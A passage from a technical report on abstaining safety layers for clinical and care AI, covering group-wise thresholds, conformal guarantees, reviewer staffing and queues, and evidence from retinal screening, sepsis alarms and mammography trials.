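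In coverage mode, the groups had nearly equal harm rates as well as equal shares of decisions kept, probably because the risk score relies heavily on the position in the sequence and the previous reward, which need not differ much between groups. For heavy hospital use, the lowest and highest group figures are identical, at 87.8% kept and 1.1% harm. Heavy users should have more unplanned admissions than other members, so identical figures probably mean that the heavy-use field held the same value for everyone.

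A team can equalise both the share of decisions the layer keeps and the harm rate among them only if the groups have similar spreads of risk or the rates happen to coincide. Suppose group A has 900 decisions with a 1% risk of harm and 100 with an 11% risk, while group B has 900 with a 2% risk and 100 with a 20% risk. If the layer keeps the safest 90% of each group, the harm rate is 1% in A and 2% in B. No threshold can bring B down to 1%, because even its safest decisions carry a 2% risk. Keeping all of A's decisions would raise its harm rate to 2% (20 harms in 1,000 decisions) and match B's, but the layer would then keep 100% of A and 90% of B, and the decisions in A with an 11% risk would no longer be reviewed.

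Neither kind of equality accounts for how much harm the fallback prevents. The corrected cost rule sets a lower limit for a group in which the fallback prevents a larger fraction of the harm, as a nurse's call might among people just out of hospital. Two groups that benefit equally from the fallback should have the same limit. If the model underestimates risk in one of them, it is better to correct the predictions than to change that group's limit.

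FG-FARL had no visible effect on estimated outcomes. In coverage mode, its value was −0.165941, which matched the global threshold to six decimal places, and imitation scored −0.165938. Basu and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such ties because their evaluation uses few facts about each member. They also ran a check with a more flexible learning method, but they treat it as unstable. It gave values from −4.3 to +4.2, even though rewards in these data never exceed zero.

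Groups with fewer than 200 calibration decisions go back to the global threshold. This is sensible, but 200 decisions give only a loose guarantee. By the paper's theorem, the share kept in a group of n decisions could fall below its target by √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the accepted chance of a larger shortfall. With n = 200 and δ = 0.05, that is almost ten percentage points, so a 90% target guarantees only about 80%. Reducing the possible shortfall to one point takes more than 18,000 decisions. The harm mode needs even more data, since 200 decisions contain only about four harms.

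### Why no method can vouch for every individual

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why using smaller and smaller groups cannot produce a guarantee for each person. In its example, a doctor predicts a range for each patient's blood pressure after treatment. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25, provided that those patients make up no more than 5% of the total. Each patient wants a range with a 95% chance of being right for someone exactly like them.

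Mathematicians had already proved that no useful method can give every individual this guarantee without assumptions about the population. If a method's guarantee holds for every individual in every possible population, its ranges must have infinite average length for almost everyone whose exact combination of facts has zero probability of recurring. The records contain nobody exactly like such a patient, so nobody can tell from them whether the patient will respond as similar patients do or completely differently. The range must therefore include every possible response to be safe in both cases.

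A safety layer has the same problem when records are detailed enough to make every member unique, because the data can't rule out that people exactly like a given member always come to harm. A layer that had to keep each individual's risk below 2% in every conceivable population could almost never let the policy act. The problem disappears if the record contains only a few yes-or-no answers, because many people then share each combination, but the guarantee covers only the average risk among people with the same answers.

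Barber and colleagues then weaken the requirement to 95% accuracy within every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population, and show that this fails too. If 5% of all ranges are wrong, a subgroup of 10% could contain all the errors, and half of its ranges would be wrong. To keep errors at 5% in the worst such subgroup, the overall error rate has to be 0.5%. They prove that essentially no method can improve on the crude solution of using 99.5% ranges for everyone.

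If risk changes gradually between similar members, neighbours' records are informative about a member, and local estimates improve as records accumulate. The Waymark method relies on this assumption, and Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal local guarantee. The assumption fails when a member differs from apparent neighbours because of something unrecorded, such as a recent eviction.

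### Guarantees that remain

A team can still have a guarantee for each group that it names in advance. If the groups don't overlap, it can calibrate each one separately. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, extend this to overlapping groups, so that one member can count as a woman, a person over 65 and a person with diabetes. For every group G on the list, the probability that the method delivers lies between 1 − α and

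1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) · P(G)),

where n is the number of calibration cases and P(G) is the group's share of the population. With 20 groups, 10,000 cases and a group that makes up 5% of the population, a 90% target gives between 90% and 94%. For a group of 1%, the upper end passes 100% and says nothing. When the method ranks risk scores, this is the probability that the layer keeps a case, so it still does not limit harm.

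Guarantees for neighbourhoods are weaker. Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, warn that a plain local quantile, the kind in the Waymark system, can lose even the guarantee for the whole population, and they cite a proof that the true average can be far above or below the target. They instead pick a random point near the new case and weight past cases by their closeness to that point. The new case is then no longer at the exact centre of its neighbourhood, which makes it comparable with the past cases around it. This restores the overall guarantee and adds an approximate one for regions of reasonable size. The approximate guarantee might hold for patients within a five-year age range, for example, but not for those aged exactly 25.75.

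Because the point is random, the same member could pass on one run and fail on the next, which a care coordinator would struggle to explain. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, found that local methods were unstable when they repeated their tests with different random seeds and data splits. On hospital records, several methods improved reliability for sensitive groups, but often produced much larger sets of possible answers. If a layer abstains when several answers remain possible, larger sets mean more cases for staff.

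A small group may have too few calibration cases to set a threshold. In the Alzheimer's study, a group needed at least 9 for a 90% guarantee and 19 for a 95% one. With fewer, the textbook procedure sets no limit, which in a safety layer would let every case in the group through. Zhong and colleagues used the largest observed score instead, which keeps the predicted range finite but makes it too narrow. For people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, ranges meant to contain the true value at 95% of visits contained it at 58%.

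They fixed most of this by reusing their records. They trained ten models, each without a different tenth of the patients, and had each model score the patients it had not seen. That raised the typical number of calibration visits per group from about 17 to 78. They also kept each group's range at least as wide as the range for everyone. With both changes, the figure for the gene-variant group rose from 58% to 93%. The figure for patients with severe symptoms and at least one copy of the variant stayed at about 91%, because only about a dozen calibration cases were available.

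A lower risk limit is more cautious, so the counterpart of their second change is to use the lower of the group limit and the global limit. Barber and colleagues apply the same principle to any number of groups by using the most cautious setting among all the groups that include the person, always counting the whole population as one of them. If the limits are 3.8% for everyone, 4.5% for people over 65 and 3.1% for people with diabetes, the limit for a 70-year-old with diabetes is 3.1%.

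Combining limits this way can also control harm if the team sets each limit from outcomes with Bai and Jin's simple rule. That rule bounds the share of a group's cases that the layer keeps and that end in harm. Lowering a limit can only remove cases from that share, so the bound holds in every listed group at once. Adding a group to the list can lower some members' limits but never raises any, so it can send more cases to staff, but never fewer.

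## Staffing the cases the system hands over

The threshold for sending cases to reviewers also sets their workload. With too few reviewers, cases wait, and high-risk members may get help too late.

### How many reviewers

Suppose a programme makes 2,000 decisions a day and hands over 12.1% of them, the share that the Waymark threshold blocked. A review takes 12 minutes, and each reviewer has six productive hours a day. The number of reviewers needed is

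decisions × hand-over rate × minutes per review / (60 × productive hours), rounded up.

This gives 242 reviews, which take about 48 hours and require 8.07 reviewers, so the programme needs at least nine. At a hand-over rate of 20%, there are 400 reviews, which take 80 hours and require 14 reviewers.

These figures count people at work on a given day. If each works 220 of the year's 260 weekdays, the programme has to employ eleven to have nine present. Rounding also hides the fact that the nine reviewers are busy 90% of the time and the fourteen 95%, so the larger team would need a fifteenth member to have the same slack.

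### Why waits grow

Reviewers can keep up only if cases arrive more slowly than the team can review them. If 242 cases arrive each day, nine reviewers are enough because they can complete 270 reviews a day. Eight can complete only 240, so their backlog grows by about two cases a day for as long as the programme runs.

A team can have enough capacity on average and still leave people waiting, because cases arrive in bunches, some reviews run long, and idle time in a quiet hour can't be used in a busy one. The table applies Erlang C, a standard queueing formula, to the nine reviewers. It assumes that cases arrive at random during working hours and that review times vary widely.

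| Minutes per review | Share of time reviewers are busy | Average wait in working time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 82% | 3 minutes |
| 12 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 13 | 97% | 45 minutes |
| 14 | Over 100% | Grows without limit |

If each review takes 13 minutes instead of 12, the long-run wait is five times as long. If the layer hands over 18% of cases one day, or 360 cases, 90 of them are still waiting at closing time. The team needs more than three days to clear them, because it has room for only 28 extra reviews on a normal day.

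Many outreach programmes would score all their members overnight, leaving the whole day's cases waiting when staff arrive. Nine reviewers need 5.4 hours for 242 cases, so the order of the list determines who waits until the afternoon.

Delaying a review does more damage when harm follows quickly. Suppose the 6.7% harm rate among the handed-over Waymark cases is spread evenly over 30 days, and a prompt review prevents a fifth of that harm. If every review happens a day late, a thirtieth of the benefit is lost, or about one preventable harm every nine working days. For a ventilator setting, the whole benefit could be lost within an hour, so a queue is not an acceptable fallback.

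### When there are too few reviewers

A team that can't hire more reviewers can raise the risk limit, rank cases by the value of a review, or let a simple rule handle the low-stakes cases.

Raising the limit returns the least risky of the blocked cases to the learned policy. To judge whether those cases were worth reviewing, a team can start from the break-even cost that Singh and colleagues derive, which is the harm from mistakes that abstention avoids, divided by the share of cases handed over. If the fallback prevents a fifth of the harm in the Waymark example, the average review lowers admission risk by 1.3 percentage points. At the earlier exchange rate of 50 staff hours per admission, a 12-minute review takes staff time equivalent to 0.4 points. But a higher limit removes the reviews of cases just above the current 3.77% limit, where a review lowers the risk by only about 0.75 points.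 That is still more than the staff time is worth, so a team that raises the limit for lack of staff is giving up reviews worth doing.

Ranking by value works better than ranking by risk when the fallback helps some members much more than others. Suppose one member has a 9% risk and a review would prevent a twentieth of it, while another has a 5% risk and a review would prevent two-fifths, perhaps because the member has run out of insulin. The first review would lower the member's risk by 0.45 percentage points and the second by 2, but a list sorted by risk would put the first member ahead.

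Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that if reviewers can take only a fixed share of cases, they should get the ones where their expected accuracy exceeds the machine's by the most. This is the corrected cost rule with c raised until the handed-over cases fit the available time. The software finds this value of c with a running counter for each reviewer or model, which goes up when that one receives more than its agreed share and down when it receives less. In experiments with human annotators, classifiers and language models, the method beat random assignment at the same workloads, though random assignment is a weak baseline. The agreed share is also a quota, so reviewers get their cases even if they are no better than the machine at any of them. Because the quota is a long-run average, it doesn't limit the queue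 on a particular day.

Evidence on how much the ranking matters comes from outside health care. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, compared two ways of ranking 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and there was capacity to review 144. The first ranking used the risk of error, and the second multiplied that risk by how correctable and how serious the error was. Almost all the answers selected by either ranking were wrong, but a reviewer could correct about 43 of the errors in the first list from the evidence, compared with about 102 in the second.

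The second ranking left more of the serious errors unreviewed. Park and colleagues also assigned the correctability scores themselves, by type of error, whereas a care team would have to estimate how much a nurse's call helps each kind of member. If the team wrongly assumes that calls don't help the sickest members, those members drop off the list and nobody discovers the mistake. Reserving some review slots for the highest-risk members, whatever their estimated benefit, would guard against this.

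A simple rule can decide cases in which the choice hardly matters, such as whether a routine reminder goes out today or tomorrow. If half of the 242 cases were like this, five reviewers could handle the rest. The team would still have to track the harm rate for cases decided by the rule, because nobody reviews them.

### A threshold that follows the backlog

The limit can also move during the day. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that answers a question or sends it to a queue for experts. They assign a penalty to each wrong answer, each expert review, and each round a question waits. They prove that the best policy defers when the expected penalty for the model's mistake exceeds the penalty for the review plus the penalty for the extra waiting it causes.

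For example, suppose one round of waiting is a hundredth as bad as a mistake, and experts finish one review every two rounds. A question that joins an empty queue spends about two rounds there, so, ignoring the review fee and later arrivals, deferring it is worthwhile if the model's chance of error is above roughly 2%. If four questions are already waiting, the new one spends about ten rounds in the queue, and the threshold for deferring rises to roughly 10%.

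The system also has to learn how reliable the model is, and it sees the right answer only when it defers. If it relies on the model too early, it stops deferring and gets no more answers that could correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore assumes the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the completed reviews. They prove that the extra loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as long as the model's accuracy is not too close to the limit. In a test on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account reduced losses when experts were slow and made no difference when they finished each review before the next question arrived.

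Because the method starts out pessimistic, a new system hands over more cases than it will later, so a team using it would need its largest staff at launch. The theory also assumes that experts are always right and that waiting is equally harmful for everyone. The method's most worrying feature for a safety layer is that when the queue is full, the model answers everything itself, including the questions it is most likely to get wrong. In care, the overflow should go to a conservative default. The moving limit also means that two members with the same risk can get different treatment because one of them came up on a busy day, and staff should know this before they have to explain it.

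### Retinal screening in Thailand

The best-documented case of a hand-over that went badly is screening in Thailand for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million patients, and aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year.

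*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses had eye images reviewed before the software arrived. They photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. Results typically came back one to two weeks later. If an image looked abnormal, some nurses sent it by instant message and usually had an answer within days.

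Google researchers visited 11 clinics over eight months to see how nurses used the company's system, which could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. The system was trained on high-quality scans and did not grade images below a set quality, which is a form of abstention. In busy clinics with poor lighting, it rejected more than a fifth of the images.

The fallback was a visit to a specialist at another clinic on another day. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* lists the resulting concerns about patients' time, costs and travel. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing it. Slow internet added to the delays. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. When the system worked, though, nurses liked it, and one screened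 1,000 patients on her own.

The team then changed the fallback. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, eye specialists began to review the ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, to check that a referral was necessary before the patient had to travel. The team could do this without changing the quality threshold. The new fallback takes a few minutes of a specialist's time instead of a day of the patient's, which is worthwhile if specialists are available to do the reviews.

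*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the prospective study, which ran at nine primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020 and included 7,651 patients. The system detected 91.4% of the patients with sight-threatening disease, while the retina specialists who checked the images detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the patients without it. According to a review article in Retinal Physician, between 8% and 39% of images in the study were rejected. A staffing plan based on the average could therefore leave some clinics badly short of staff.

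The study referred 31.5% of patients because of disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. At that rate, screening 60% of Thailand's 4.5 million patients would produce about 850,000 referrals a year. If the 200 retinal specialists handled all of them, each would see about 17 extra patients every working day.

The study also did not show that the system saved specialists time, because specialists checked every image as a safety measure. In a 2022 commentary, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee call the expected improvements in workload and follow-up attendance "implied but unproven". They add that more screening may achieve little if patients can't get specialist care afterwards.

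### What later screening programmes found

Later studies give some support to the hope of better attendance. The *Retinal Physician* review describes a randomised trial in young people with diabetes. Everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye-care provider. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people screened with AI support were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist follow-up appointment. The low completion rate among those referred also points to a risk with fallback rules. If a system hands people over to another clinic and most of them never go, nobody assesses their cases.

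Rejection rates depend heavily on the product. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, one system could not analyse the images of 438 of 1,716 patients (25.5%), while another advised excluding images from 120 of them (7.0%). A low rate isn't necessarily better. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a system in India that accepted 99.5% of images. Human graders judged 50 of the 686 eyes ungradable, and 21 of these had cataracts, but the system flagged no eyes with cataracts as ungradable.

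Poor image quality can be a sign of disease. According to *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, about half of patients with ungradable images have a significant eye problem. The original Thai rule of referring them all therefore had a sound medical reason, and specialists who review the images first have to be careful not to send these patients home.

False alarms affect staffing as much as rejected images do. The *Retinal Physician* review describes a test in which eight systems, run on English screening records, flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy. If every flagged case went to a human grader, the best system would remove 77% of England's 2.2 million yearly screenings from the graders' queue, and the worst would remove 26%. A programme that hired enough graders for the best system but bought the worst would have more than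 three times the work it expected.

Subash (2026) reports in *Oman turns to AI to tackle diabetes-related blindness* that Oman's national programme cut waiting lists at specialist eye clinics by 87% after screening more than 43,000 patients and sending about 30% of them for examination. The newspaper report gives no comparison group and doesn't explain how the programme measured the lists, so readers can't tell how much of the drop came from the software and how much from any extra clinics or staff.

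### How people judge the cases they receive

The 12 minutes in the staffing calculation probably come from an ordinary mix of cases, but reviewers receive a harder mix. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied software that looks for animals in wildlife photographs. It was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and would have been right on 57.7% of those it handed over. Human accuracy also dropped, from about 96% for volunteers on the full collection to 58.4% for the experiment's participants on a selection of handed-over photographs. This gap overstates the effect because the researchers chose half of the selection from the software's mistakes and the participants were not the original volunteers.

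Bondi and colleagues then tested what to tell reviewers. Each of 198 participants judged 80 handed-over photographs under four conditions. Telling them only that the software had deferred raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%, perhaps because they looked more carefully. Showing them the software's guess lowered accuracy overall. When the guess was wrong, participants who saw only the guess were right 41.9% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

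*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a less welcome effect among 259 hospital clinicians, who were asked to treat patients with acute respiratory failure described in written cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination, and the AI scored each diagnosis separately. In one group, the AI withheld its wrong scores and a few right ones, and clinicians were told that it had deferred. The results below cover the diagnoses for which the AI was wrong or withheld its score.

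| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's scores, mostly wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Abstaining prevented the unneeded treatments that wrong scores had caused, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as they had with the wrong scores. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the disease was absent, or focused on the diagnoses that had a visible score. Yet every clinician had first confirmed that a deferral did not indicate whether the disease was present. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 points among the others, so practice may help. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced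 group also contained more physicians.

The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to later errors. The direction of the effect still matters for a safety layer, since a missed treatment is often the more dangerous mistake. In the photograph study, the software withheld its only answer, while in the hospital study it withheld some answers and showed others. A care team whose system withholds only some answers should word its message as an instruction, such as "Pneumonia not assessed: please check", and test it on its own staff. It should also measure the harm rate of the fallback with the message in place, because the old figure for usual care comes from people who had never seen such a message.

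### Keeping reviewers in practice

The most direct evidence of the skill degradation that the FDA warns about comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight suspicious growths. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction, but in only 22.4% in the three months after.

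The study was observational, so a change in patients or working conditions could explain some of the drop. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and that the heavier workload might be to blame. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may instead have come to expect the software's prompts. Either would affect a patient examined while the software is down in much the same way.

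No comparable study exists for outreach staff, but leaving them a random share of routine cases takes little enough time to be worth doing without one. If that share takes up 10% of the nine reviewers' time, they have 48.6 hours left for 48.4 hours of handed-over work, which is far too small a margin. Adding a tenth reviewer brings the load back to 90% of the remaining hours.

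## Evidence on harm from clinical use

Researchers can test whether a safety layer reduces the number of people harmed only in live use, though they can use old records to see which cases it would hand over. The most informative live studies are on hospital sepsis alarms and breast scan reading.

### From old records to a controlled trial

Zhao arranges the evidence for a learned policy in six levels, each of which depends on the ones below it. The table applies these levels to the outreach team.

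| Rung | What the team has to find out |
|---|---|
| Formulation | Whether the recorded actions and outcomes mean what they seem to mean, for example whether a visit on the record took place or was only ordered |
| Identification | Whether the records hold enough similar cases, and enough of the staff's reasons, to compare actions |
| Estimation | Whether several methods of off-policy evaluation favour the policy over usual care and simple rules |
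| Stress testing | Whether the result survives another definition of harm, a staff shortage or a change in members |
| Prospective study | Whether members do better when staff use the system |
| Lifecycle | Whether the benefit lasts after launch |

By this standard, HACO's lower harm rate among kept decisions is early evidence, because it comes from sorting old records. Live evidence matters because a new policy can put members in situations that those records rarely contain, for example by replacing most home visits with texts.

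Zhao recommends that prospective evaluation begin with a silent run, followed by limited use by staff and then a controlled study. A silent run exposes nobody to a bad recommendation, but it does not measure the effect on harm.

Zhao expects that, in some settings, a policy that abstains appropriately will do more good than one that always acts. Testing this directly requires comparing the same policy with and without abstention. Most studies instead compare a whole system with usual care or a different model, which mixes the effect of abstention with the effects of the system's other differences.

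A direct test need not be large, because it can randomise only the cases that the layer flags. The system handles all other cases the same way with or without the layer. Suppose the layer flags 12.1% of decisions, as in the Waymark records, and that flagged cases end in harm 6.7% of the time if the policy acts and 5.4% if the fallback does. A trial with 80% power would then need about 5,000 flagged cases in each group, drawn from roughly 82,000 decisions. A trial that randomised every decision would need about 204,000 decisions, because the unflagged cases dilute the difference.

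A trial that assigns actions at random is ethical only where either action would be acceptable. To test an alarm, a hospital could show the score for a random half of the flagged patients and withhold it for the others.

### A sepsis alarm that can abstain

Sepsis sets in when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment can save lives. COMPOSER, a program from the University of California San Diego, looks for early signs of it every hour in emergency and intensive-care patients. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe how it works:

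1. It takes 40 facts about the patient, such as heart rate and blood tests, and gives old measurements less weight than fresh ones. A neural network compresses the result into a short list of numbers.
2. It compares this list with two stored sets from earlier patients, one septic and one non-septic. For each set, it calculates what share of the stored cases are at least as unusual as the new one.
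3. If that share is 5% or less in both sets, the patient fits neither, and COMPOSER marks the hour as indeterminate.
4. Otherwise, a second network estimates the risk of sepsis, and an alarm goes off if the risk is above a threshold.

Unlike HACO's check, which looks for risky cases, this one tests whether a case is familiar, so a very ill patient passes if earlier septic patients looked similar. The developers chose the stored cases by trying different cut-offs for missing data and prediction error, favouring those that missed little sepsis. As a result, the 5% setting doesn't determine how often COMPOSER abstains. In the tests it abstained in 14% to 25% of patient-hours, depending on the unit.

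The data covered 515,720 hospital encounters in San Diego and at Emory University Hospital, about 93,000 of which were used to train the model. COMPOSER marked roughly 20% of non-septic hours and 8% of septic hours as indeterminate. In the typical test group, it marked every septic hour as indeterminate for only 1.1% of septic patients.

In Emory's intensive-care units, which had supplied no training data, COMPOSER gave 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, while a comparison model gave 0.296. In a full 20-bed unit, that is fewer than one false alarm an hour compared with about six. But the comparison model was a plain neural network that used the same inputs without COMPOSER's weighting of old measurements or its abstention check, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from abstaining.

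The figures are also hard to reconcile. False alarms fell by 85%, but the share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. If both figures count alarms the same way, correct alarms must also have fallen by about five-sixths. But COMPOSER still flagged 91% of septic patients at least once, so the two figures probably count alarms differently.

COMPOSER had mixed results against the commercial alarm already running in San Diego. In intensive care, it gave 0.029 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.132 for the commercial alarm. In the emergency department, the false alarm rates were nearly equal, at 0.05 and 0.047, and the commercial alarm was right more often (35.9% against 20.8%). But COMPOSER warned earlier there, a median of 2.1 hours before the first antibiotic order, compared with 0.6 hours for the commercial alarm.

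Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by the reason for abstaining, so that staff order more blood tests for a patient with many missing values. Without such a step, the fallback is usual care.

### Deaths before and after the alarm

Two San Diego emergency departments began using COMPOSER in December 2022, after a silent period in which doctors reviewed its output. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients who had sepsis in the 23 months before the launch with 1,152 in the five months after.

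In-hospital mortality was 10.3% before COMPOSER was introduced and 9.5% after. A statistical model fitted to the earlier months predicted that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER. The reported reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 lives, is the difference between the predicted and observed rates.

More than half of the reduction therefore comes from a rise that the model predicted but that was not observed. The unadjusted difference of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The prediction is reasonable, since the later period fell largely in winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse, but without it there is very little evidence of a reduction.

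An alarm can also change who counts as having sepsis. The study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, both of which doctors order. If the alarm led doctors to treat milder infections, more low-risk patients would be counted, and mortality would fall even if the alarm saved no lives. Recorded cases rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, but severity at diagnosis was much the same in both periods, which suggests that any such effect was small.

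The fall in deaths was significant at only one of the two hospitals. In their commentary *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024) suggest that patients at the other hospital, which takes the most complex cases, may have been too ill for faster treatment to help. They add that staff may have worked differently because they knew they were being observed.

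Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the study can't show whether abstention helped, because no patients had the alarm without its abstention check. The launch also included training for nurses, regular feedback and a quick way to message the doctor, any of which may have helped.

The check may have helped by keeping alarms rare enough for nurses to take seriously. Nurses received about 235 alarms a month, fewer than two per nurse, and left only 5.9% unanswered. In more than half of cases they replied that they would tell a doctor immediately. But the check may have suppressed some correct alarms, and Boussina and colleagues don't report outcomes separately for indeterminate patients. They also didn't study patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

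### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

The next version, COMPOSER-LLM, adds a fallback for uncertain cases, which Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) define by risk score in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. The alarm still goes off when the score is above 0.75. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, where most alarms had been false, a language model searches the patient's notes for signs such as fever, chest pain or a suspected bacterial infection. A probability formula then ranks severe sepsis against 18 conditions that resemble it. In this range, the alarm goes off only if sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

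The design suits the problem because the fallback has information the first model lacks. The developers tested it on records from late 2023 and then in a silent run in May and June 2024.

| | COMPOSER alone | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Old records: septic patients detected | 72.9% | 72.1% |
| Old records: alarms that were right | 22.6% | 52.9% |
| Old records: false alarms per patient-hour | 0.037 | 0.0087 |
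| Silent run: septic patients detected | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Silent run: alarms that were right | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| Silent run: false alarms per patient-hour | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

This is much closer to the right comparison, because the same risk model runs with and without the extra step. False alarms were about three-quarters lower with the step, with almost no loss of detection.

The counting rule makes the new version look better than it is, though. An alarm for a septic patient counted as correct if sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five, but an alarm for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. If sepsis ranked third for a patient who did not have it, the alarm could therefore go off without being counted as false. The reported detection rates also overstate detection across the whole department, because the study included only patients whose score had passed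 0.5 at least once.

Two of the study's authors reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that in 31 of them there was reason to suspect a bacterial infection when the alarm went off, so those alarms may have been useful. But reason to suspect an infection does not establish that the patient had one, and reviewers from outside the project would have been more convincing.

The departments put the new version into live use in August 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares the eight months after the change with the 20 months before it. Staff answered "no infection suspected" to 18–22% of alarms, down from 25–30%. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but this could be due to chance.

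The number of alarms nearly doubled, from about 127 a month (2,539 in 20 months) to about 247 a month (1,978 in eight months). The lower entry score of 0.5 may explain part of the increase. Unless the counting method changed between the two periods, staff dismissed a smaller share of alarms but a larger number, about 45 to 54 a month compared with 32 to 38 before. The abstract gives no figures on deaths or organ damage, so it is unknown whether the language model made patients safer.

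### Learning from past readings when to defer

CoDoC, published by Google researchers in 2023, is an early attempt to learn from past cases when clinicians do better than an AI. It needs no access to the existing AI's internal workings or to the images. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) lists three inputs for each past case: the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy.

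CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each AI score. It defers to the clinicians at scores where they did better, given how the user weighs missed disease against false positives. Typically the AI decides cases with very low or very high scores, and clinicians decide those in between.

Few past images show disease, so many different cut-offs fit the old cases equally well, and some of them will fail on new ones (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*). CoDoC smooths its estimates, so each one also draws on cases with similar scores. This gives a single range of scores for deferral.

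In the UK, two readers interpret each mammogram, and a further opinion may settle disagreements. On past scans from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than this process without missing more cancers, and reduced the reading workload by 66%.

Another setting, chosen to find more cancers, detected 71.0% of them, compared with 67.6% for the human readers, but it correctly cleared fewer healthy women (95.1% against 96.1%). Dvijotham and colleagues count 95.1% as no worse because they allowed a margin of five percentage points. In this group, the setting would have found about 14 more cancers and recalled about 250 more healthy women. Some programmes would accept that trade-off.

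Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them. For the other two, they showed that no rule based on the AI's score could have significantly improved results. Before paying for anything else, a builder can use a few hundred past cases to check whether clinicians are clearly better than the AI within some range of scores.

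All of this evidence is retrospective, and Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical". The clinicians in the records read an ordinary mix of scans, without knowing that some were difficult for a machine.

### Mammograms that need less reading

The largest trial of routing by AI is the more recent Swedish MASAI trial in breast screening. Software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. About 90% of scans went to a single reader. Women in the control group had the standard two readers and no AI.

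*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final result for 105,915 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and were found before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cases compared with 93. The difference could be due to chance, because the plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The upper end of that range is just inside the limit of 20% more that the trial had set in advance.

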